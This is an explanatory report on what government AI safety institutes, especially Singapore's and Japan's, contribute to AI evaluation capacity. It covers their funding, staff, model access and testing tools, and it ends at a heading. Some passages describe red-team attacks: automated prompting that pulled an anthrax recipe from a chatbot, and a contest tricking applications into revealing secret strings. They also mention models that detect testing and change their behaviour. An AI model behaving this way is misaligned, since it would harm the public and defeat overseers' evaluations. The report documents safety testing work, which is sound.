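# What Smaller States' AI Safety Institutes Add to Global Technical Capacity

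## What government AI safety institutes do and what counts as technical capacity

An AI safety institute is a public body that evaluates advanced AI systems or develops methods for doing so. Britain announced the first in November 2023. The United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France have since set up their own. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, does comparable work alongside its duties as a regulator. Not all of these bodies have "safety" in their names. The British one changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) later that year, and the French one goes by the acronym INESIA.

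UK AISI and US CAISI work most closely with the companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The bodies of Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and the EU get less attention. Identifying what these six contribute that the UK and US institutes do not requires knowing what such an institute does and what it needs to do it well.

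### The work of an institute

Most of the work starts with building tests. An evaluation is a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model and a rule for scoring the results. One UK AISI evaluation tests hacking skill with a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The human time makes the result easier to interpret than a percentage alone. Institutes also build tests with outside firms. In October 2026 the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed, reusable test) for the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

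Running a test takes judgement because the right method depends on its purpose. To find out the worst a model could do, an evaluator has to draw out its best performance by trying different prompts, supplying suitable tools and allowing enough attempts, a process called elicitation. To find out how a product will behave with ordinary users, the evaluator should leave most of that out. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out some basic rules agreed by governments that cooperate on these methods. Evaluators should fix the purpose before starting, check the results for faults (by reading transcripts, for instance), attach estimates of uncertainty, and describe the method well enough for others to repeat it. Checking is necessary because a model can fail a hacking task either because it lacks the skill or because the test software crashed,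 and the score alone does not show which.

Institutes also study safeguards, meaning the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and the filters around the model that block them. The New York Times describes how four experts on UK AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, asked a chatbot for help making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team passes such findings to the developer, who tries to fix the fault and reports back.

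Institutes also report what they learn to their own governments. In November 2026 UK AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee while calling for a G20 agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Institutes contribute to standards as well. US CAISI worked with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to draw up ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps ranging from monitoring for unexpected activity to notifying the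 government.

Doing this work does not make an institute a regulator. UK AISI has no regulatory power and works with what developers agree to give it. The EU AI Office is the clearest exception, because its requests are backed by law.

### From Bletchley Park to a network of ten

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told then prime minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) describes the next steps. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency, formally established an American institute in February 2024, and in April the two governments agreed to develop tests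 together. At the next summit, held in Seoul that May, a wider group of governments agreed to cooperate, and more institutes followed.

They came together as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the six bodies make up more than half of it. In the mission statement, members committed to share research, develop good testing practice, find common ways of reading test results and spread technical tools so that more countries could take part. The US institute became chair. Members also reviewed the results of a first joint test, on a model from Meta.

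A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", and the stated purpose narrowed to the science of measurement. The American body had dropped the word some months earlier, when the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented US CAISI as a "pro-innovation, pro-science" successor. All ten members, including the United States, stayed in the Network.

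### What technical capacity consists of

An institute's technical capacity consists of skilled staff, computing power, test sets and software, access to models, authority to decide what to test and publish, and lasting funding. An outsider can check each of these at least roughly. Membership of the Network is a poor indicator of what an institute can find out.

The most useful measure of an institute's staff is how many people can write and run evaluations. Total headcount is misleading because it may include policy officers or people on loan from other agencies. Pay also affects whom an institute can hire. At UK AISI, everyone below the senior leaders earns at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. A government that offers ordinary civil-service salaries has to recruit such people from universities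 or take them on loan.

An institute needs computing power to run models on its own machines and to repeat tests often enough to get meaningful results. The AI Security Institute claims on its *About* page to have priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. British researchers share those facilities, so the institute's main advantage is its priority in using them.

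Test sets and software are the easiest items on the list to share. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations, and any institute can use it. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorts what the two leading institutes hold by how risky it is to share. She recommends that they share evaluation software and standards by default. She puts pre-release access to models and the models' weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) in a "high trust" class that should not be shared across the Network, though a trusted ally might get them bilaterally, because leaks could help rivals or criminals and companies may stop cooperating if their secrets are passed on. If she is right, a new institute can catch up on tools by downloading them, but it mostly has to secure access to models itself. Thurnherr also warns that if institutes share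 too much and all use the same methods, they will all miss the same things, which is one argument for having several of them do their own work.

Authority over an evaluation takes two forms. Design authority is the power to decide what the evaluation tests, which tasks it uses and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation needs. An institute may have design authority and still depend on a company for model access and on another ministry for computing power.

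Technical capacity also includes the right to publish, which is less secure than it looks. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, raised with two White House officials reports that US CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. By November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the centre had stopped making its research public. The stop cannot have covered everything, since the ten incident practices and the chemistry benchmark both appeared in October. The missing publications were the reports on how particular AI systems performed. Those results may still inform the government that paid for them, but no other institute can check them or build on them. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private. There is a good reason for some secrecy, because a full account of how evaluators drew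 a dangerous ability out of a model would also show others how to do it. The Network lists what to share and what to withhold among its open questions.

Technical capacity depends on continuous funding, which is easy to overlook in a year when money is available. Models change every few months, so test results soon become outdated. Measuring a trend requires running comparable tests for years, with people who remember how the earlier ones worked.

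### Levels of model access

Access to a model comes in degrees, and the degree settles which questions an evaluator can answer.

Through the public interface, the chat window or API that any customer can use, an evaluator can measure how well a model's safeguards hold against an attacker, or whether they hold less well in Korean than in English. This access reveals much less about what the model can do. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have given an expert answer.

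Evaluators can resolve that ambiguity by testing the model without its safeguards. The developer supplies a version that lacks the training to refuse, or switches off the filters, and the evaluator measures the model's ability directly. Running the same tasks on the protected version then shows how much the safeguards block. The distinction matters because safeguards break, as the anthrax exercise showed, and an attacker can then use whatever ability the underlying model has. A developer will give an unprotected version only to someone it trusts to keep it secure.

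Inspection of internals means looking at the numbers a model computes while it works and, for models that reason in text before they answer, at the unedited reasoning. It is relevant to questions that a model's answers alone cannot settle, such as whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, which UK AISI studies. A harmless model and one that behaves harmlessly whenever it detects a test can give identical answers throughout an evaluation. Internal evidence might distinguish them, though methods for interpreting it are still at an early stage. A developer can allow this inspection on its own machines without handing over a copy of the model.

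Evaluators have the most freedom with open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download. Anyone with enough computing power can run one without asking the developer. An evaluator can read the model's internals, retrain it to see how easily a criminal could remove its refusals, and return to an unchanged copy years later. The evaluator cannot tell from the weights what data the model was trained on, however, and open-weight models tend to be somewhat behind the best. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber capabilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute limited to open weights can therefore study roughly the cyber capabilities that the best models had half a year ago.

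Access also varies in timing. An evaluator with pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before customers get it, can influence whether and how the developer releases it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The New York Times reports that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and that the institute's findings came out six days after the announcement. Even UK AISI has incomplete access. Its website describes "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the newspaper reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. The newspaper's claim is more specific, and the website's phrase could refer to little more than conversations about safety work.

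### The British and American yardstick

The figures for the two leading institutes in 2026 are further apart than their countries' places in the AI industry would suggest.

| Measure | UK AISI | US CAISI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | over 100 technical staff (October) | "tiny", after departures; no headcount (November) | AI Security Institute; AP |
| Annual funding | £66 million (June) | $10 million (November) | AI Security Institute; AP |
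| Leadership | interim director (May) | acting director, who also heads the parent institute (November) | The New York Times; AP |

At spring 2026 exchange rates, the British budget is about $88 million, eight or nine times the American one, though both figures need some adjustment. The American $10 million is a ceiling. Federal Budget IQ quotes the 2026 budget agreement as granting "up to" that amount, and the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) places it within $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, includes a government loan and puts the year's total at about $15 million. The centre's budget also understates what the American state can do, because the centre can draw on expertise elsewhere in government. In 2024 its predecessor set up a task force with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security to test models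 for national security risks.

Hardly anyone in Washington seems to think the sum is enough. IFP calculated that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a legal basis, put the need close to $100 million. It also reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte at a hearing that more resources would certainly help. These estimates also give an idea of what a full testing programme costs in other countries. Britain's £66 million falls near the top of the range.

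British funding is also growing. Mint's *AI oversight* counts £240 million granted to UK AISI in 2025, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October 2026. How much annual funding rises will depend on how many years the new money has to cover. The institute also supports outside research through the Alignment Project, a fund for work on making AI systems behave as intended. The fund had reached £27 million by February 2026, including partners' contributions, and the institute reported 60 projects under it.

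Both institutes get their models by agreement with developers. UK AISI has tested Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and has a memorandum on joint research with Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in 2024. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) reports that the centre now has a part in the administration's scheme for testing frontier models before deployment, and that there is a plan to move three of its senior officials into the White House. By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though US CAISI remains the more familiar name. It may well have access to more models than it did two years ago while disclosing less about them.

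Britain is in one respect an odd yardstick, because it is itself a middle power, as the term is usually used for a state with real economic and scientific weight that is neither the United States nor China. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the country must not rely entirely on technology built overseas, and ministers in Japan or Canada could say the same. UK AISI is grouped with US CAISI here because of its staff, money and access, which one would not predict from Britain's national income.

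How Britain got that access matters for the six bodies. Thurnherr credits location, since Britain, like the United States, is home to a frontier developer, Google DeepMind in London. But location cannot explain Britain's access to Mythos, which an American company built and had no obligation to show to the British government. An early start, a large technical team and a record of finding faults that developers wanted to fix probably mattered more, and other governments could in principle acquire all of these. Close ties between the British and American intelligence services may also have helped, and among the six only Canada has anything similar. Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that he was opening up the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but the announcement gave no detail on whether that would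 include the models themselves.

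## Singapore's institute and the testing tools it supplies

On 22 May 2024, in the week of the Seoul summit, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as the Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA is a government agency that promotes and regulates the digital economy. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, IMDA develops baseline policy, deals with foreign institutes, and shares the technical work with the centre. Many of the institute's results therefore appear under IMDA's name, and an outsider can't always tell which of the two produced them.

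### Money, staff and mandate

In June 2022 IMDA appointed the university to set up a centre for research on privacy protection, data sharing and digital identity, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. AI safety was not its original subject. IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre with a S$50 million grant, which The Edge Markets reported would last five years. That is just under US$8 million a year at the January 2026 exchange rate, less than a tenth of UK AISI's budget, and it has to cover all the centre's research. The grant began on 1 October 2022, so a five-year term would end in September 2027. In November 2026 the Digital Trust Centre's website still listed the grant as its source of funding.

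Neither that website nor the institute's About page gives the institute's headcount or a separate budget for it. The closest figure is the centre's aim of training 100 people for digital trust research, which gives little indication of how many of them can write and run an AI evaluation. IMDA's staff also do some of the institute's work, and the S$50 million may not cover their salaries. The institute may receive more money. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government promised over S$1 billion for public AI research through 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities. The institute's share is unclear.

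The institute's testing focuses on whether models behave safely across languages and cultures, and on what can go wrong with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. It also studies social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Singapore AISI's *Our Work* lists some longer-term research, for instance on making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The Singapore institute's About page does not include weapons or hacking, which occupy much of UK AISI's time, among its focus areas.

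### How Moonshot works

Moonshot is a free, open-source program for testing language models and the applications that companies build on them. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026) credits it to the agency's BizTech Group, while OECD's *Project Moonshot* credits the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up. The institute adds features it needs for its own tests.

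A test begins with a dataset, a list of prompts, often with the correct answers attached. In Moonshot's documentation, a "recipe" combines one or more datasets with prompt templates (standard wording placed around each prompt) and a metric for scoring the answers. A "cookbook" groups recipes on one theme. Users can write all of these themselves or choose from existing ones, which, according to AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, range from well-known benchmarks such as Google's BigBench to tests of Tamil and of medical knowledge.

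The user then links the model to Moonshot with a connector, a piece of code that sends prompts to the model through its API and collects the replies. A company can write a connector to test its own chatbot, and AI Verify Foundation's *Run Moonshot with custom LLM Application* shows how. Moonshot can test almost any system that takes in text and returns text this way, but only through its prompts and replies.

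To start a run, the user picks a cookbook and a model in the browser and names the run. AI Verify Foundation's *Quick Start Guide* also describes an option to use fewer prompts per recipe, which makes a trial run quicker and cheaper. Moonshot also has attack modules, based on published techniques, that generate hostile prompts automatically, because human attackers are too slow to cover everything.

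Scoring is simple when a question has one right answer. For open-ended replies, Moonshot can use a judge model, a language model that grades the answers of the model under test. In a worked example from the AI Verify Foundation, the prompts are designed to make an application reveal protected files. GPT-4o grades each reply as acceptable or not, and the program converts the refusal rate into a grade from 0 to 100. One of the standard cookbooks, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, requires access to Meta's classifier Llama Guard, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *(UI) How to Run Benchmark Tests*. Singapore therefore controls the design of its tests but sometimes depends on American companies' models to grade the answers.

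Moonshot produces a report at the end of a test, but if the test is multilingual, someone who reads the language still has to check the judge model's grades. The evaluator exports the prompts, replies and grades and sends them to human annotators. The Network divided the work similarly in its language test of February 2025. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, and speakers from each member institute then reviewed the replies (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

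IMDA gives two examples of other organisations using Moonshot. The Singapore University of Technology and Design, working with Amazon Web Services, used it to find that an AI tutor answered questions outside its subject and made things up. The National University of Singapore and the company ELGO AI applied it to a system that assesses the risks of student activities. AI Singapore, a national research programme, teaches developers to connect models from the Hugging Face library to Moonshot, and the institute has used it in the Network's tests of agents. Outside the Network's tests, all these users are in Singapore. Moonshot probably suits a company checking a chatbot before launch better than an institute trying to draw out a frontier model's best performance. The first kind of check is clearly needed. ELGO AI's chief executive, Lee Gang, estimates that perhaps one AI provider in ten asks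 how to evaluate a product properly.

### Testing the judge models

Any program that depends on judge models will grade unreliably if they do. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), researchers at IMDA and Canada's National Research Council, examined this problem in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, which the institute lists as joint work with its Canadian counterpart. They used 300 queries about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 about violence, crime and similar harms. GPT-4o-Mini answered all of them. The researchers translated the queries and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and also produced ten paraphrases of each answer in the advice group. Six judge models then graded every version on six criteria, including safety, helpfulness and the presence of a warning. A reliable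 judge should give a translated answer the same grade as the original.

Counting how often the grades match can overstate a judge's consistency, so the researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge Command-A gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.67% of the time on the advice queries, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict, so its grades would have matched almost as often by chance. Most judges did much better on the violence queries, with safety alphas between 0.37 and 0.80.

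The judges' ratings also differed, partly because they applied different definitions of "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Someone has to write down what counts as a safe answer before the test begins, because more computing power would not settle this kind of disagreement.

The study had no human grades for comparison, so it measured consistency rather than correctness. A judge that made the same mistakes in all six languages would get a perfect score. The translations came from Google Translate, so some of the inconsistency may reflect bad translation. Even so, the result is a good reason not to accept an automated safety score for, say, a Hindi-language AI financial adviser until a Hindi speaker has read a sample of its answers.

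### Attacks in fourteen countries

IMDA has also run two contests in which people attack AI systems in their own languages. In the first, held in November 2024, experts from nine Asian countries tried to get four models to produce harmful stereotypes and found over 1,000 prompts that worked, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. More than 300 members of the public joined an online round that December.

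The second, in January 2026, was about data leaks. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 people, sent by partner institutes in 14 countries, came to Singapore to attack seven simulated applications. Each application held a secret string of text, and attackers scored by making the application reveal it. Everyone had three hours, half for the English versions and half for versions in a regional language such as Khmer, Thai or Korean. IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated the share of attempts that succeeded.

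| Type of attack | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent in the wording | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Using unusual characters or encodings | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Exploiting social or cultural norms | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Framing the request as another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

Attacks with unusual characters showed the clearest difference, working more than twice as often in the regional languages as in English. Reframing the request worked about equally well in both. Social and cultural attacks worked better in English, but the comparison is loose because the English ones mostly imitated an administrator's formal commands, while the regional ones drew on local authority and manners. Attacks also transferred poorly between languages. The Vietnamese team solved its easy challenges within half an hour, then tried Vietnamese prompts on applications in other languages,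 such as Malay, with less success. IMDA concludes that safety training in English cannot fix leaks in regional languages, and the Vietnamese team's results support this better than the averages do.

These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking languages, because each country's applications ran on one of two models, so a difference between Thai and Hindi could be a difference between models. Both were open-weight models of modest size, Google's Gemma 3 and a version of Gemma that AI Singapore adapted for the region. The contest therefore shows weaknesses in the kind of cheap application a local company might deploy, and frontier models may well behave differently.

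In smaller projects, the institute has also worked with Japan's institute on translating local safety benchmarks and with South Korea's on studying whether agents leak data during routine office tasks.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore also organises meetings where scientists from rival countries and companies agree on what safety research the world needs most. Over 100 people attended the first on 26 April 2025, and the resulting list of priorities appeared on 8 May, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The second took place on 18 and 19 May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, sets out its results.

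Singapore's role in this is mostly as a convener. None of the three lead writers works for its government. IMDA holds one of the fourteen seats on the steering committee and shares the secretariat with two non-governmental groups, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 29 governments, and on other recent lists of research priorities. The organisers sent it to the committee and all participants and revised it over several rounds of comments. This process tends to keep whatever nobody strongly objects to, so the text is better evidence of what participants agree on than of which problem is most urgent.

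The 2026 edition sorts research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. The last became a separate area in this edition because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased. The priorities include having developers deliberately retrain open-weight models for harm before release, to see what a criminal could do with them afterwards, and designing evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. A companion report gives ten principles for managing agents, such as granting an agent only the permissions its task requires.

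The argument for sharing safety knowledge is based on self-interest. Companies and countries compete on what AI can do, but an accident anywhere can hurt all of them, and some safety knowledge gives its owner little advantage. Casper and Mindermann compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which share information about aviation safety. The comparison works for risk thresholds or incident reports, but it is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities because, as Thurnherr warned, a detailed account can help people who intend harm.

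The list of contributors is perhaps more remarkable than the text. It includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office. China is not a member of the Network, so the meeting gave those officials contact with people from Chinese companies that the Network does not provide. No one on the list gives US CAISI as an affiliation. All the contributors took part in a personal capacity, and the document provides no funding and is not binding. It is hard to establish whether any funder has changed its plans because of it.

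### Partners and access to models

Singapore AISI describes its cooperation with other institutes as specific projects, namely the studies with Japan, Canada and South Korea and the Network's joint tests. These let the partners share prompts, methods and annotators. In 2024 Singapore was also talking to the American and British institutes about joint research, exchanging good practice and training experts, according to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*, which does not list access to models among the topics.

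The About page mentions no agreement with a frontier developer, and none of the work described here needed pre-release access to models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* shows that developers supported the first contest, whose four models included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Both of those models were already on general release. The judge study reached its six models through OpenRouter, a commercial service open to any customer, and the language test of February 2025 used two open-weight models.

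### Why Singapore organises shared tests

Multilingual testing depends more on people who know the languages than on access to secrets. Even a rich institute is unlikely to employ evaluators who read Khmer, Telugu and Kiswahili. Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the AI institute at the National University of Singapore, told IMDA that lack of data is the most important obstacle, because building sets of attacks for many cultures takes so much time. By organising the work, Singapore gets prompts from a dozen or more countries, along with annotators it could hardly have hired itself. It also needs them for testing at home, where Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and English are all official languages.

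The organiser also has a large say in the method. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore helped design the 2025 language test and led the part of a later exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks by agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI companies, cites the language test in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English. A citation matters much less than a repaired safeguard, but Singapore got it without access to any company's unreleased model.

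Singapore also has a commercial motive. *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) presents it as a small state that uses strong institutions to turn technology to national advantage, and its work on testing fits that description. In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot that brings testing firms together with companies using generative AI, partly to grow the market for testing services, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. This motive helps explain why Singapore's work deals far more with ordinary business applications than with weapons.

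In return, Singapore gives away its software, runs tests for other countries and pays much of the cost of bringing people together. It also offers a meeting place that both sides of the AI rivalry will use. Lam Kwok Yan, who heads the Digital Trust Centre, says most people see the country as a neutral and trusted partner. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the guest list of the 2026 meeting supports his claim. The same neutrality may count against Singapore when an American developer decides which governments can test an unreleased model, because a body on good terms with Beijing is harder to trust with secrets.

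## Japan's institute and its work across ministries

Prime minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of a Japanese institute in December 2023, a month after Britain announced its own, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, an April 2026 Cabinet Office paper on how to strengthen the institute. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024, three months before Singapore's. Japan placed it in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency, rather than in a university as Singapore did, and asked much of the rest of the government to take part.

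### Twelve ministries and a small office

Twelve ministries and agencies belong to J-AISI, including those for defence, policing, health and agriculture. Five technical bodies also belong: the IPA, the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the national laboratories for industrial science (AIST) and communications (NICT). According to slides dated 1 July (J-AISI, 2026), a council under the Cabinet Office handles government policy on AI safety, a steering committee under the institute's director assesses projects, and the office at the IPA does the daily work. The slides call the IPA the "Innovation Platform Agency". The director, Akiko Murakami, worked at IBM Japan before joining the insurance group Sompo in 2021, and she is still Sompo's chief data officer.

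J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" and says that this slows it down. Its members have different rules for handling information, and decisions pass through several layers. This could become a serious problem if J-AISI wants to test unreleased models, because developers will want to know who can see them. The Cabinet Office has proposed using security clearances to protect such information.

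J-AISI's job is to study evaluation methods and standards, collect knowledge about AI safety from Japanese industry and universities, and work with institutes abroad. The Cabinet Office also describes the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, which helps explain why so much of its work is for companies.

The institute is more than a year older than Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025. J-AISI plans to provide technical support for government investigations under Article 16 of the Act into matters such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. Article 18 requires a national AI plan, and in the first one, adopted in December 2025, the cabinet promised to strengthen the institute. Its place in government is still unsettled. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party wants the Cabinet Office to share responsibility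 for it with the existing ministries, which would require a change in the law.

### Thirty people and a much larger budget

J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. The Cabinet Office counted 31 in April, some of whom also held posts at the IPA or RIKEN. Neither figure shows how many staff can write and run an evaluation. The government's targets are much higher.

| People | Status | Source |
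|---|---|---|
| about 30 | in post, March 2026 | J-AISI |
| 60 | target for the year to March 2027 | Cabinet Office |
| 100 | target for the year to March 2029 | Cabinet Office |
| 200 | prime minister's instruction of December 2025, no date | Cabinet Office |

The figure of 60 comes from the Liberal Democratic Party's urgent proposal of 19 December, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). On the same day, prime minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200, the size of the British institute. J-AISI's slides of July 2026 describe its structure but give no headcount, so it is unclear how many of the 30 new first-year posts it has filled.

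In February 2026 the government began asking ministries to lend J-AISI some of its new staff for a year or two, and by April it had a provisional list of 13 posts. Five were for guidelines, data quality and certification, three for administration, three for security, one for relations with foreign institutes and one for surveys of how people use AI. Few of these staff would be likely to spend their time testing models. J-AISI was separately hiring engineers, mainly researchers, and its ability to run evaluations depends more on how many of them it can find. It complains that AI specialists are scarce and that civil-service pay rules make them harder to hire. The party's proposal would let it pay more than the civil service does.

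The institute's funding has grown faster than its staff. The Cabinet Office lists ¥380 million for the institute in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, about $2.4 million at the November 2026 exchange rate. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion, or about $55 million, to strengthen it. That is more than five times what US CAISI may spend in a year and over 60% of UK AISI's annual funding.

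The comparison overstates Japan's funding, because the ¥8.8 billion is a one-off sum that includes money for AIST's research on robots that work alongside people. The money also funds methods for checking Japanese-language output and guidelines for AI agents. Pre-release testing of frontier models gets only a preparatory study and first steps towards a dedicated test facility. An office of 30 can hardly spend that much without passing a lot of it to contractors and partner bodies. The party also asked for regular operating grants, which would help more with hiring permanent staff, but in April the government was still considering them.

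### From written guides to a testing tool

The institute's two main guides are for companies that build or sell AI systems. A company can use the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* as a checklist when it decides what to test. The company takes a general concern such as privacy, works out how its product could fail, and writes test questions that would reveal the failure. It can also use the guide to explain its choices to managers and customers. The March 2025 revision added examples for models that handle images or sound as well as text.

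The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* explains how to attack one's own system. J-AISI tried the method on a prototype and attached the detailed procedures and reports to the revised guide, so a company's testers have a worked example to follow. They can find attacks to use in a separate catalogue that the institute compiled from academic papers.

Both guides leave the reader to write prompts and decide how to score the answers. J-AISI found that many companies lacked the expertise to do this, so in September 2025 it released a free, open-source program with test data to put the guides into practice. A company can run the tests as they are or change the code and data to suit its product. About ten companies then joined a task force to compare the program with what they needed, and J-AISI planned to improve it from fiscal 2026.

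The program serves much the same users as Singapore's Moonshot. J-AISI built its own partly to have something concrete to show other institutes when explaining Japan's approach.

Other publications deal with responding to AI incidents, managing data quality and appointing a chief AI officer. J-AISI and METI also jointly run the study group behind the government's AI Guidelines for Business, and J-AISI staff chaired the drafting of two Japanese AI standards. Standards could have more effect than the guides if customers or regulators require them. More than 30 organisations have joined J-AISI's working groups, which try out evaluations in fields such as healthcare and robotics. The Cabinet Office wants to use the institute's benchmarks in a third-party certification scheme.

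### AnswerCarefully and the limits of translation

NII, one of the five partner bodies, made AnswerCarefully, a test set for the safety of answers in Japanese. Japan needs its own test set because the correct answer to a question in an English one can be wrong in Japan. Suppose an English test includes a question about which number to call when someone has collapsed, and the answer key lists 911. A literal translation would keep that answer, so a model would get full marks for telling a user in Osaka to dial 911, even though the number for an ambulance in Japan is 119.

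A translator who notices this can correct the key. Missing questions are harder to fix. A test written in English is unlikely to cover a local swindle or an insult that only a Japanese speaker would recognise, so someone who knows the country has to write those questions from scratch. A Japanese test set has the same limits in other countries, so the joint work with Singapore on translating local benchmarks involves local knowledge as well as language.

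The Cabinet Office reports that NII built a dataset to make Japanese-language output safer and that J-AISI gave it to other countries under its own name. The description fits AnswerCarefully, though the Cabinet Office does not name the dataset. In October 2025, J-AISI started a national project to develop further Japanese tests, with subcommittees that design benchmarks and prepare sample data. *JAI-Trust* (Murakami, 2026) presents a project of the same name to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. In its second national AI plan, published in July 2026, the Cabinet Office (2026) also promised public test facilities and AI evaluation "based on Japan's culture and customs".

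### The memorandum with Anthropic

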